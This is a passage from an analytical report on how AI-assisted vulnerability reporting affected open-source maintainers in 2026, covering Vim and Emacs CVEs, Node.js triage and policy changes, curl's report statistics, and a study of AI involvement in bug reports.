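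The Emacs maintainers declined to change anything and attributed the problem to Git. They had good grounds, because Git, not Emacs, starts the program. Nguyen's own references include a 2022 article describing how the same setting endangers other code editors and command prompts, so a change in Git would protect everyone, not only Emacs users. The attack also needs an archive or a shared drive, because Git doesn't copy these settings when someone downloads a project in the usual way.

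Nguyen also had a point, because the user only wanted to read a text file and Emacs called Git without asking. He proposed that Emacs switch off the setting whenever it calls Git, and reported that this blocked the attack in his test. VPNCentral's *Claude reportedly found zero-day RCE bugs in Vim and GNU Emacs* took this as support for the idea that the attack depends on the Git integration and is not purely a flaw in how Emacs reads files. The change would go into the part of Emacs that works with Git, and it would have taken little work, whoever was to blame.

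Both sides agreed on what happens when the file is opened but disagreed about whose security boundary it crosses, and more accurate AI tools won't resolve that disagreement. This report didn't add to Emacs's vulnerability count, whereas Vim's rose by one after a very similar prompt.

### Severity scores and practical risk

CVE-2026-34714 received a severity score of 9.2 out of 10, according to daily.dev's *Vim and GNU Emacs*. The score follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines the conditions an attack requires with the damage it can do. It is high because the flaw lets an attacker run any command, which is close to the worst possible damage. But CVSS doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to get a victim into a situation where the attack works.

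That is much harder with a text editor than with a web browser. A browser fetches hundreds of files that the user didn't choose from many servers, and an attacker who controls any of those servers can try to exploit it. With Vim, the attacker has to place a crafted file in something that people will deliberately install and edit, as Eclectic's *Vim Vulnerabilities Fixed in Debian Unstable* explains. The victim must also be running an affected version. The tab panel was new, so many people were still using an older Vim without it, and in June Debian listed none of its releases as vulnerable to CVE-2026-34714.

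Different people can also rate the same flaw differently. Vim's developers rated a July flaw in the file browser's menus as medium, according to Linux From Scratch's notice, but its CVE record, CVE-2026-73078, has a score of 8.6, which counts as high. In August, CISA separately found no exploitation and no way to automate an attack, although a successful attack would give the attacker full control.

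glibc's security team avoids the problem by assigning no CVSS scores and leaving them to those who deploy the library, but others then fill the gap. OSV's *CVE-2026-5450* gives the one-byte scanf overflow a 9.8, a critical score that assumes an easy attack over the network with no action by the user. O'Donell had written that its real impact might be limited to a few unusual, purpose-built programs. In December the flaw was still waiting for triage in Debian 12, which suggests that Debian's developers did not treat it as an emergency either.

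A Vim flaw is still a real risk for programmers, who regularly download strangers' code and open it in an editor. Several of the 2026 vulnerabilities could be exploited this way. In one, if a user opened a Python file from a hostile project and asked Vim for a completion, Vim ran code from the folder next to the file. In another, which Vim's developers fixed in November, jumping to a function's definition could make Vim contact an attacker's server and send it values from the user's environment, where programmers often keep passwords and access keys.

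## What Node.js measured, and how it changed its security process

The glibc and Vim advisories cover only the flaws that their maintainers accepted, but the Node.js security team also counted the reports it received. Most of the Node.js figures come from the OpenJS Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Node.js and many other JavaScript projects.

### The holiday reports and the Signal threshold

Node.js typically received six or seven security reports a month, according to the OpenJS Foundation's *AI is stress-testing open source security. It's time to step up*. Between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026 it received more than 30, compared with three in the same period a year earlier. Node.js normally acknowledges a report within five days and gives a fuller answer within ten, but warns that responses can take longer when its volunteers are away at the end of the year. The Node.js team wrote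 in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) that low-quality reports had been increasing for years and now exceeded what it could handle.

Some of the holiday reports may have been valid. The Node.js notice gives over 30 as the total number the team received, whereas the OpenJS Foundation (2026) wrote of "over 30 invalid reports" in its first-quarter update. The notice is the better source because it came from the project itself.

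At an OpenJS Foundation (2026) meeting on 2 February, participants noted that the reports were taking a lot of effort to evaluate. Rafael Gonzaga, who prepares Node.js's security releases, suggested asking at OpenSSF meetings what other projects were seeing. Node.js's maintainers were discussing the volume of reports two months before Stenberg's LinkedIn post, though they were then complaining about bad reports.

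They first responded by accepting reports only from people with a good record. HackerOne gives people who report flaws on its platform a score called Signal. When a project closes a report, the reporter gains or loses reputation depending on the outcome, which ranges from "spam" to "resolved". Signal is the average change per report, and only the last 365 days count towards the minimum score a project sets, according to HackerOne's *Signal and Impact*. Scores run from -10 to 7, and people get one only after they have more than three closed reports, according to HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation*.

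Node.js set its Signal threshold at 1.0. If a resolved report adds seven points and a spam report subtracts ten, someone with three resolved reports and one spam report has a Signal of 2.75 and can submit a report to Node.js, while someone with two of each has -1.5 and can't.

At first, newcomers without a score could still send a limited number of reports. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* describes such an arrangement, in which people can send up to three trial reports and must then wait 90 days unless a project accepts one. Node.js ended this option on 19 February, and newcomers have since had to use the foundation's Slack to contact someone in charge of security releases.

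A Signal threshold is less reliable when AI tools are cheap, because the score is based on a person's past reports. Someone who earned their score through careful work can now submit a tool's findings without checking them.

### The rise in February and March

The OpenJS Foundation (2026) reported in its second-quarter update that reports rose 4.6-fold in February, after AI agents that scan code had become available, but it didn't give the baseline. If the baseline was the usual six or seven a month, Node.js received about 30 reports in February, roughly as many as over the holidays. In March it received 65, or about 15 a week, nearly twice the rate Stenberg gave for curl in April.

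The same update mentions 352 reports on HackerOne over the two years before the second quarter. That is nearly 15 a month, more than twice the normal rate of six or seven. Excluding the holiday period, February and March, the average is still about eleven. A rise in the autumn of 2025 could explain part of the gap, because Node.js's security lead wrote in February that the surge had been going on for six months. The foundation may also have counted differently in its two texts. March was unusual by either measure, at about ten times the normal rate and more than four times the two-year average.

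The March reports came after Node.js had stopped accepting HackerOne reports from newcomers, so nearly all of them should have come from people with a record of accepted reports. The restriction may have kept out many more reports, but the number Node.js received didn't fall.

Around the same time, Node.js lost the funding for its bug bounty. Since 2016, the bounties had been paid by the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund financed by software companies. The fund had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to people who found flaws and 20% towards fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The fund stopped taking new submissions because AI had upset the balance between finding flaws and fixing them.

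curl had ended its bounty by choice, to discourage bad reports. Node.js had no say in the matter and no budget of its own to continue, as the project explained in Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. It went on accepting reports through HackerOne without paying for them.

In September the OpenJS Foundation announced a replacement fund, starting with Node.js. Half of the money is for people who find flaws and half is for maintainers who fix them and prepare releases. This gives maintainers a much larger share than the Internet Bug Bounty did. The first two partners are the security companies Socket and Aikido.

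### The proposal to handle reports in public

In February Node.js's security lead proposed moving all security reports from a private process to a public one. The lead had observed that most reports from AI tools described bugs worth fixing, but not vulnerabilities under Node.js's threat model. The reports were also very similar to one another, which suggested that people were using the same models and tools. Anyone with a capable language model could produce the same findings at any time, so the findings were effectively public already.

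The first observation is a good reason to handle ordinary bugs in public. Secrecy protects nobody from a bug that attackers can't use, and it limits how many people can help fix it. Node.js had created some of this work itself. An April 2024 version of its threat model also asked people to privately report features that made it easy for programmers to write insecure code. Node.js did not count these as vulnerabilities in its own software and would not necessarily give them CVE numbers.

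The argument based on duplicate reports is less certain. If two researchers find the same flaw in a week, an attacker with the same tool could find it too, but that doesn't mean one has. Publishing the report would reveal the flaw to attackers who hadn't found it. The proposal allowed for this by keeping an embargo for the rare cases that needed one, but somebody would have to recognise those cases before the reports became public.

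The OpenJS Foundation called the proposal controversial, and it was still on the agenda when the Node.js security team met on 14 May (Node.js, 2026). It has since become a research project, which the foundation announced on 22 October with €115,000 from the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German government body that funds open-source software. According to the foundation's *Sovereign Tech Agency Invests in OpenJS*, the study starts without assuming that more openness is better.

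The researchers will first define which classes of vulnerability the project might fix in public and which must stay secret. An AI tool will then recommend public or private handling for each report. At first nobody will act on its recommendations, so the researchers can count its mistakes before they do any harm. In the pilot that follows, Node.js will fix some suitable vulnerabilities in public and others in private, and maintainers will make the final decision on each. The researchers will mainly compare how long the two approaches take to get from a report to a released fix in every supported version. They will also record duplicates, the maintainers' effort and any accidental early disclosure.

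Gonzaga, who leads the research, said that if anyone can reproduce a flaw on demand, "we need to ask whether keeping it private actually makes us safer". The pilot should show whether fixing flaws in public is faster. It will be less informative about safety, because few attackers will exploit any given flaw and a small pilot could easily miss them.

Until then, secrecy remains the rule. Under the security policy that the OpenJS Foundation (2026) adopted on 9 November, people should still contact a project's maintainers privately before they publish anything. *Node.js 24.22.3 (LTS)* (du Hamel, 2026) lists 16 vulnerabilities fixed in that month's security release. The release's code shows that the fixes for at least 13 came from the project's private repository, and two came from the public one.

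### The changes of the second quarter

Node.js made smaller changes while the proposal was under discussion. Anyone who reports a flaw through HackerOne must now include a demonstration in JavaScript. Reporters had been sending examples in Python and other languages, which maintainers had to translate before starting triage. An AI tool can write the JavaScript version in seconds, so the rule adds little work for honest reporters and spares volunteers the translation.

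The team also began using a language model for triage. Gonzaga built a tool that compares each report with Node.js's threat model, vulnerabilities the project has accepted, known types of programming mistake and earlier reports. It returns a confidence score and an estimated severity. He tried it in May and built it into the process for the June release. With support from IBM, another developer was working on a separate classifier that would assess each report before a human looks at it.

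Neither the foundation nor Node.js has published how often these scores agree with the maintainers' decisions. A tool that learns from earlier decisions should do well on reports similar to past ones, such as duplicates and recurring misunderstandings. Unusual vulnerabilities are harder to score, and a low score could lead a tired volunteer to dismiss one.

A third change concerned Node.js's test system. The foundation described it as the removal of the security embargo for most patches, but Node.js still kept vulnerabilities secret. Outsiders could watch the tests run, so the team had to lock everyone except the technical steering committee out of the system before it could test a secret fix. It did this only shortly before a release, so fixes written weeks or months earlier failed their tests at the last minute.

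Node.js now lets only its collaborators, who have permission to change the code, see the test system. A developer can write and test a fix on the day a report comes in. More people may therefore see a fix before its release, but the public doesn't, and the report stays private.

The June release was also the first for which someone other than Gonzaga used his automated release process, which had cut the steps from 36 to seven. The project supported four versions at once in the first quarter, and is reducing that number because developers have to adapt each security fix to every supported version.

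Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project that pays for security work on open-source software, funded a post from June to December for Ulises Gascón, who coordinates CVE numbers at the foundation. One of his tasks is to write standard answers to recurring reports, such as the complaint that a program crashes when it processes very deeply nested data from a user. *Announcing the Node.js AI Security Engineer in Residence*, by Wagar-Dirks, also mentions a review step in which several AI models check each substantial security patch alongside a human.

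### Vulnerabilities fixed from January to November

The foundation's second-quarter update gives two totals for vulnerabilities in the June security release, 13 and 18. The project's own notice, *Thursday, June 18, 2026 Security Releases* (Node.js, 2026), lists 12 CVEs, two of high severity, six medium and four low. It also has six lines for updates to outside software that Node.js includes. Adding those lines to the 12 CVEs gives 18, which may explain the larger total.

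| Security release in 2026 | Vulnerabilities fixed in Node.js |
|---|---|
| 13 January | 8 |
| 24 March | 9 |
| 18 June | 12 |
| 29 July | 11 |
| 21 October | 10 |
| 11 November | 16 |

*Wednesday, July 29, 2026 Security Releases* (Node.js, 2026) gives the July figure, and *Node.js sounds the alarm* (Okunytė, 2026) gives the October figure. The six releases in the table fixed 66 vulnerabilities in total, and each fixed more than the six or seven that used to be typical. The team has announced another release for 9 December in *Wednesday, December 9, 2026 Security Releases* (Node.js, 2026).

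Severity did not fall as the number of vulnerabilities rose. The team rated seven of the November vulnerabilities as high severity, compared with two or three in each release from January to July. The October release fixed a flaw, soon nicknamed node2shell, in the code that unpacks data compressed with Brotli. Attackers could use the flaw to run their own code remotely.

Many of the other vulnerabilities have much narrower effects. Eleven of the 48 in the March, June, July and November releases concern the Permission Model, a feature that lets users limit which files or network functions a program can access. Node.js promises to enforce those limits, so any way around them is a vulnerability. But many teams have avoided the feature because they don't know what their programs need access to.

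As with Vim, some Node.js CVEs come from incomplete fixes. In June the team fixed a flaw that let Node.js reuse an encrypted connection without rechecking the server's identity, and in July it fixed a case that the June patch had missed.

Few people do this work. According to the release notes, Gonzaga and Matteo Collina, another long-standing Node.js developer, wrote the fixes for 35 of the 39 vulnerabilities in the June, July and November releases. Both also read incoming reports.

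### Collina's account of triage

Collina described that side of the work in *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), published on 9 August in his newsletter, Adventures in Nodeland. He receives 20 to 40 reports a week to triage, and others on the team handle more. Almost all of them are now AI-written. He didn't say how many concern Node.js itself and how many concern related projects, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 65 reports the whole team received in March. But even at 20 a week, he alone was getting more than that in a month.

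He added that "we usually receive 3-5 duplicates". He could have meant three to five a week, which would be a modest share of the total, or three to five copies of each finding. The second reading better fits the February proposal, where the security lead described the reports as highly duplicated.

Most of Collina's triage is explaining that the reported behaviour is outside the threat model. Reporters could often have learned this by skimming the threat model. Some reporters, human or AI, keep escalating until a maintainer gives in, so ignoring them doesn't work.

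Collina uses AI himself to answer these reports. An AI agent fetches the report from HackerOne and assesses it, and he repeatedly challenges its conclusions. Usually this produces a long explanation of why the report is wrong, which he sends to the reporter's AI. Less often, the exchange convinces him that the vulnerability is real. When he notices that a human wrote the report, he gives it much more attention.

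He has also become stricter after accepting reports he should have questioned, and would now rather push back too hard than let another false positive through. Stricter review lowers the confirmation rate in any statistic based on his decisions, even if the reports stay the same. It also makes him more likely to reject a real vulnerability, though counterarguments from an agent give him some protection.

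Before the Brotli flaw became public, Collina also wrote that most of the confirmed vulnerabilities published recently have extremely low practical applications.

### CVEs across the OpenJS projects

The OpenJS Foundation has been a CVE Numbering Authority for its projects since June 2025. It published three CVEs in the second half of 2025 and 49 in the first half of 2026, with about ten more waiting for a release. Gascón (2026) reported in *Newsletter #017* that the total for the year had reached 146 by 25 October. On 12 November the foundation put the total at 177.

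September set a monthly record with 34, even though the CNA stopped all its work on the 17th. The OpenJS Foundation (2026) had announced a break until 6 October to protect its volunteers from burnout, with an exception for emergencies, but none occurred. The foundation has scheduled another break from 18 December to 4 January, which covers most of the period when Node.js was overwhelmed a year earlier.

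The foundation's figure of more than fiftyfold growth exaggerates the change, because the CNA was new in 2025 and few projects used it. The component that Node.js uses to send web requests, undici, joined only in March 2026 and accounts for 45 of the 177. Node.js itself began to get its CVE numbers from the foundation with the November release, so its 16 vulnerabilities may make up about half of the 31 that the CNA added between 25 October and 12 November.

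It is fairer to compare periods within 2026. Before Node.js joined, the CNA published 49 CVEs in the first six months of the year, about eight a month, and 97 in the next four, about 25 a month. Projects that joined during the year may also account for some of this increase, but undici, the largest contributor, was already part of the CNA in the second quarter.

The foundation attributes the growth to "heavy triage more than a wave of new bugs". This is true if "new" means recently written, since AI tools are mostly finding mistakes that were already in the code. But the foundation counts only vulnerabilities that a project has accepted and fixed, so the rise shows that people are finding many more real flaws.

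They are also sending many more reports that don't qualify. Express and Lodash reject 70 to 90% of the reports they receive, so they confirm 10 to 30%. curl's confirmation rate in April, 15 to 16%, falls within that range. The foundation calls the rejected reports invalid but doesn't say how many of them describe ordinary bugs. No one has published a confirmation rate for Node.js itself.

### How far the record supports Stenberg's post

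The Node.js figures support Stenberg's account of volume. By March, reports to Node.js had risen about tenfold from what the foundation called a typical month, and by August one maintainer alone was handling more than that. Reports kept rising after the project raised its entry requirements and lost its bounty funding.

The February proposal is the closest match on accuracy. It describes reports of bugs that are worth fixing but aren't vulnerabilities, the same kind that Stenberg was getting at curl in April and called really good. The 49 vulnerabilities that Node.js fixed from June to November are further evidence that a fair number of reports were correct, although it isn't clear from the release notes whether AI found them.

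But the accounts from Node.js still mentioned slop. Wagar-Dirks's announcement of Gascón's post described both credible reports from AI tools and a sharp rise in worthless ones. Collina's August account is mostly about false positives, and in September the foundation still described many AI-assisted reports as "low signal".

The disagreement may partly be about what counts as a good report. A report of a harmless crash can be accurate and still take Collina an hour of argument about the threat model, so he has little reason to call it good. Node.js could settle the matter by publishing how many of its rejected reports led to an ordinary bug fix and how many described no real problem.

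## How accurate the reports are: two readings of the evidence

By the autumn of 2026, maintainers were describing similar AI-written reports in opposite terms. On 22 October Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all made with some help from AI, and that made-up findings had almost vanished. In June the maintainer of Little CMS, a library that keeps colours consistent between cameras, screens and printers, had complained of "AI-generated noise presented as urgent". The reports they received probably did differ. But a report can also be right about the code and of little use to the maintainer who has to read it, and the two sides often count different things.

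### The case that the reports are mostly right

People who call the reports accurate usually mean that the reports point to real mistakes in the code. The best evidence that they do comes from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for finding vulnerabilities in important open-source projects. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic emailed curl 45 findings at once on 5 November, and that curl's maintainers agreed that 41 of them identified a real problem.

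AI tools had done much worse a year earlier. In October 2025 the maintainers finished going through 809 suspected problems that ZeroPath and Aisle had found in curl. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025* that they had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them. By 18 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's email, they had dealt with about 30 of the 45 new findings, or two thirds. The comparison somewhat favors the newer tool, because the 2025 lists included raw output that nobody had reviewed, whereas Anthropic's findings came with reproducers (small programs or scripts that trigger the flaw).

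In September 2026, Aisle reported another 160 bugs to curl that it had found while looking for vulnerabilities, and told the team that none of them was a vulnerability. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] September 25, 2026* that most were genuine bugs and that many came with a patch.

Reports from individual researchers also improved. In one week of December 2025, curl received twelve submissions through HackerOne. The team confirmed none of them, and several were slop, according to *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, although some good reports arrived by email around the same time. The April week, with one confirmed vulnerability among seven reports, was already better.

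Reproducers make this improvement easier to believe. Stenberg wrote in October that AI-written reports often include a good one, and that producing it, once a really complicated part of a reporter's work, now takes a prompt or two. A maintainer who can run the reproducer doesn't have to rely on the description. Such a test would have exposed the invented HTTP/3 attack of May 2025, which came with a fake debugging session.

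### The case that most reports are a burden

Little CMS's *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026) describes how the project's maintainer tested whether reporters were checking their tools' findings. The maintainer added a comment to an unimportant part of the code, warning that it could overflow. An overflow was impossible there because the program had already checked the size of the data elsewhere. Within days, people were reporting a "high importance vulnerability" at that spot, without any analysis or steps to reproduce it. Most of them didn't answer when the maintainer wrote back.

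This is good evidence that some people forward a tool's output without checking it, since anyone who had tried to trigger the overflow would have failed. It doesn't show how common they are, because the trap catches only careless reporters and the maintainer didn't say how many reports there were. Nobody knows how many researchers looked at the same code, saw that it was safe and wrote nothing.

The false comment was also well suited to misleading AI tools. In his review of a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model, Stenberg (2026) listed the ability to notice when a comment disagrees with the code as one of the strengths of AI analysers. Maintainers' comments are usually reliable, so a tool that uses them will find more real bugs. It will also raise a false alarm when a maintainer plants a false comment, unless the tool or its user then follows the data through the rest of the program.

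Little CMS's other example involved a real bug. A crafted colour profile could make the library read a few bytes too far, which at worst made some programs stop with an error. The maintainer had already fixed it when someone took the bug from the public record of code changes and reported it as a vulnerability. It became CVE-2026-41254, and more reports followed, each more alarmist than the last. The original report was accurate if judged by whether the bug was real, but it gave the maintainer nothing to fix.

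curl's maintainers get many reports of real bugs that they don't think matter for security. Stenberg, in *Scrutinize our assessments*, described a label for reports whose security risk is either nil or below even the lowest severity level. In another post, he complained that AI models now put together "crazy sequences or option combinations" that make curl do something unexpected. Often nobody would use such a combination in practice. In other cases the fault would occur every time, so the programmer would notice it at once. Publishing a CVE for such a bug makes work for security teams around the world and protects no users.

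One bug of this kind occupied curl for months. curl could wrongly accept a website's certificate if the name in the address began with a dot. Such names are illegal in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, so an attacker would normally have needed local access as well as a suitable certificate. The maintainers fixed the bug in December 2025 and added tests, but refused to assign a CVE. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees the CVE catalogue. MITRE asked curl about the decision three times before agreeing with it on 24 June 2026. Stenberg doesn't say whether AI was involved, but the case shows how much work a correct report can create even after the bug is fixed.

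The kernel's security team was seeing duplicate reports every day in the spring. Duplicates take up maintainers' time even when they are accurate, because only the first report of a bug contains anything new. AI-written reports also take longer to read. Stenberg says every report is now hundreds of lines long and often repetitive.

*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) is a set of slides for a talk on 6 October at Netnod, a Swedish operator of internet infrastructure. It quotes an estimate by the company Contrast Security of the cost of reviewing an AI scan's findings. The scan covered a program with 1.8 million lines, cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If a security engineer spent half an hour on each, the review would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, before any fixes. Contrast Security sells security software. The half hour is an assumption and may be too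 low, since Stenberg said that assessing each issue at curl takes hours to days.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open-source projects, surveyed 234 open-source maintainers and contributors. The results also seem to contradict the claim that slop has gone. In *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, Zorz (2026) reported that maintainers of projects with over 50 contributors judged nearly one in three incoming code changes to be low quality or AI-generated, compared with about one in four across all projects. On the large projects, burnout had become the maintainers' main worry about AI-assisted work.

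But the survey covered pull requests (proposed changes to the code), not bug reports. Its category also combines low-quality and AI-generated work, so a careful change written with AI would be included. The maintainers estimated their answers rather than counting pull requests.

curl's experience that month suggests that the two kinds of contribution can differ in quality. In *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg described a steep rise in pull requests made with AI, some of them not very good. He suspected that some contributors didn't understand the changes they were submitting. The project limited everyone to two open pull requests at a time. Two days earlier he had called the vulnerability reports typically accurate. The survey is therefore good evidence that AI has added to maintainers' work, but weak evidence about the accuracy of security reports.

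### What curl's own figures count

At Netnod, Stenberg used four charts to assess the accuracy of reports up to September 2026. They showed the share that was slop, the share that described ordinary bugs, the share that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities, and the share that was either a bug or a vulnerability. In his slides, he wrote that the slop rate had stayed low. He described AI as "great at finding bugs" but weak at understanding security context, and the reports as technically correct but "often wrong about security".

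In November he said that about 43% of the year's vulnerability reports were ordinary bugs. If the April confirmation rate of 15 to 16% was typical of the year, nearly 60% of the reports described a real bug or vulnerability. About 40% did not, though few of those were slop in the old sense. Some will have described behaviour that curl already documents, which he calls a common theme. It isn't clear how he counts duplicates.

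Both readings fit curl's figures. A modest majority of reports identified a real flaw, but about five in six reports were not vulnerabilities. Stenberg doesn't blame this entirely on AI. He says human reporters are also bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability.

Accuracy and workload can rise together. The following example uses numbers close to curl's, not actual counts from 2026. Bloomberg Law gave the number of reports in 2025 as 181. If 5% of those were vulnerabilities, there were about 9 vulnerabilities and 172 other reports. If the number of reports then doubled to 362 and the confirmation rate rose to 15.5%, there would be about 56 vulnerabilities and 306 other reports.

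| Illustrative example | 181 reports at 5% | 362 reports at 15.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | about 9 | about 56 |
| Reports that are not vulnerabilities | about 172 | about 306 |

Each report is now three times as likely to be a vulnerability, but the team also has 134 more reports that aren't. If 43% of all the reports describe ordinary bugs, those make up about 156 of the 306 reports that aren't vulnerabilities, and the other 150 describe nothing that needs fixing. In the first year, there would have been 172 such reports if every rejected report had been worthless. The proportion of useless reports would have fallen a great deal, but a maintainer might hardly notice, because their number would have barely changed and there are now also more than 200 real flaws to deal with.

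Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that by 26 May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. On several days in late October, it got about ten. That burst included real vulnerabilities. Five were waiting for the next release on 16 October, as Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*, and thirteen were waiting eight days later. In April, the team had confirmed only a few a week.

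Stenberg repeatedly raised his forecast of how many vulnerabilities curl would publish in 2026. In April he expected close to 50, which would have been a record. He raised the forecast to about 60 in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026* and to more than 70 a week later in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. The release later that month fixed 18 vulnerabilities, more than any previous curl release, according to *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*. In *[Daniel's week] September 18, 2026*, he wrote that the project had published 45 and had at least 20 more waiting, and he wondered whether the year would end below 80.

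By 17 November, the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, 62% more than the April forecast, with six weeks of the year left. It had also refused all vulnerability reports in July, a break that Stenberg (2026) described in *What the bliss taught us*. At a confirmation rate of 15.5%, 81 vulnerabilities would correspond to about 520 reports, nearly three times as many as in all of 2025.

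### Mythos in May and OSS Scanner in November

Two scans with Anthropic's tools show how much the measured accuracy depends on what one counts. For both, curl's maintainers checked every claimed vulnerability and published the results.

The first scan used Mythos, a model that Anthropic initially gave only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. Stenberg was offered access and accepted, but never received it, and someone else ran the scan for him. The report, dated 6 May, covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg found the word "confirmed" amusing, since only the AI had confirmed them. After several hours of checking, his team agreed that one was a vulnerability, which it rated low severity, and judged another to be an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives, because curl's documentation already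 described the shortcomings.

The same Mythos report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, and the team found barely any false positives among them. Four of the five flaws it listed as vulnerabilities, however, were not vulnerabilities.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. He had good reason to doubt that it was far ahead of other tools on curl, but a single scan of one project is weak evidence about the model in general. curl was also an unusually hard target, because other AI tools had already led to two to three hundred fixes there over the previous eight to ten months, removing many of the easier bugs. Stenberg made this point himself, and added that all modern AI models are much better at finding flaws than traditional analysers.

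OSS Scanner produced a longer list in November, with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Anthropic had rated one medium and the other 44 low. The curl team confirmed five, including the medium one, which it downgraded to low. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining finding was completely wrong. It described correct code as a flaw and proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it claimed to fix.

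| | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |
| All security reports to curl in 2026, estimated | 100% | 15–16% | about 43% | about 41% |

About 91% of OSS Scanner's findings were real problems, compared with nearly 60% of all reports to curl. But only 11% were vulnerabilities, a lower share than among all reports. Stenberg considered the findings high quality but "way too eager" to call something a vulnerability.

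Part of the difference comes from a change in curl's standards. The team had recently raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, and now more often treats very unlikely problems as ordinary bugs. Some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities in the spring. For the same reason, curl's confirmation rate could fall even if the reports don't change.

A third review, in early June, had a similar result. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code, apparently using OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. One was a confirmed vulnerability, and the others were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives.

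Even Anthropic's correct findings took maintainers effort to handle. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. Many of the bugs were theoretical, and no user had ever run into them. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

### Severity and the flaw fixed in curl 8.23.0

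A high confirmation rate would be a poor argument for reading every report if nearly all the vulnerabilities were trivial. For most of 2026, curl's record suggested that they were. In May, Stenberg wrote that every vulnerability found in curl over the last few years had been low or medium severity, and that the most recent one rated high was from October 2023. The thirteen waiting for release in early June were also all low or medium. At Netnod, he said that new findings tended to be less serious.

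By then the team knew of one exception, a flaw that Luna Tong of Anthropic had reported on 15 September. It was found with OSS Scanner, the service that later produced the 45 mostly trivial findings. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated its severity high and brought the next release forward by two weeks. curl 8.23.0 came out on 14 October with fixes for 24 vulnerabilities, including this one, CVE-2026-92392.

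The flaw is a use-after-free, meaning that a program keeps using memory after releasing it. It affects uploads over HTTP/2, which can carry several transfers over one connection. A malicious server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and then cancels the transfer, but leaves the connection open. curl releases the memory that held its record of the transfer but keeps a pointer to that memory.

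When the application later shuts down the connection, curl may store new data from the server in that same place. It then treats the data as the old record, which contains the address of a function to run, so the server can choose which code curl runs next. In the process, curl reveals some of its memory addresses, which the attacker needs because modern operating systems place programs at random locations.

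Stenberg considered a successful attack very unlikely. The victim must upload about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server, and memory must be arranged in a particular way that differs between systems and applications. The attacker also has only about 23 bytes to work with. Most attempts would just crash curl, so the team rated the flaw high rather than critical. It is still more serious than a bug that requires a strange combination of options, because it can let a stranger run code through software with billions of copies.

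A confirmation rate gives this flaw the same weight as each of the other 23 in the release. This weakness matters for both readings. The average report gives little reason to hurry, but ignoring the reports as a group risks missing a flaw like this one. Quick sorting helps a good deal. Stenberg says his team could quickly place over 90% of submissions in recent years below high severity. Someone still has to look at each report, though, and the volume led curl to start handling minor vulnerabilities in public in late October.

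Tong's report also shows what AI tools can contribute when used skillfully. It included a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and Stenberg called both the report and the reproducer "awesome". According to the May report on Mythos, the tool had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, a class that includes use-after-free bugs. Stenberg doesn't say when the bug Tong reported was introduced, so it may not have been in the code Mythos examined.

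### A study of 120,918 bug reports

curl is one project, and the OpenJS projects Express and Lodash, which reject 70 to 90% of what they receive, are two more. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit*, published a much broader study in November. They collected 120,918 bug reports that people had filed between January 2024 and September 2026 in 101 open-source projects. They chose 100 of these at random from 376 popular and active projects on GitHub and added the Linux kernel.

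A language model read each report and its discussion, and recorded whether AI had played a part and what the maintainers decided. A second model did the same, and three human reviewers settled their disagreements. The researchers then compared reports from the same project and the same three months, so that a strict project or an unusual period would not distort the result.

The study found evidence of AI use in 3,000 reports, or 2.5%. The share rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 11.1% in September 2026. In most of these cases, a person had run into a problem and used AI to diagnose it, suggest a fix or write the report. AI found the bug in only 396 cases, 372 of them from 2026. The true numbers are probably higher, since people don't always mention using AI, and the study counts a report as ordinary if they don't.

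The 396 reports of AI-found bugs most closely resemble what curl, Vim and Node.js have been receiving. Maintainers accepted 26% of them as valid and rejected 12%. They never reached a clear verdict on the other 62%.

| Reports | Valid | Invalid | No clear verdict | Valid share of those with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI found the bug | 25.5% | 12.1% | 62.4% | 67.8% |
| A person found the bug and used AI | 32.5% | 20.6% | 47.0% | 61.2% |
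| No sign of AI | 29.2% | 27.8% | 43.0% | 51.3% |

Maintainers confirmed two thirds of the AI-found bugs on which they reached a verdict, which supports an optimistic reading, but only about a quarter of all reports of AI-found bugs, which supports a pessimistic one. The raw percentages make AI look better than it is, because AI-involved reports are more common in some projects and periods than in others. After adjusting for this, Liu and colleagues found that among reports with a verdict, those with and without AI were about equally likely to be valid. Among all reports, including those without a verdict, the valid share was about 11 percentage points lower for AI-found bugs than for comparable reports without AI.

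Among AI-involved reports with a verdict, the valid share rose by nearly five percentage points per quarter. But the share without a verdict also grew, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, so some of the increase in valid reports could come from maintainers judging the clear cases and leaving the doubtful ones open.

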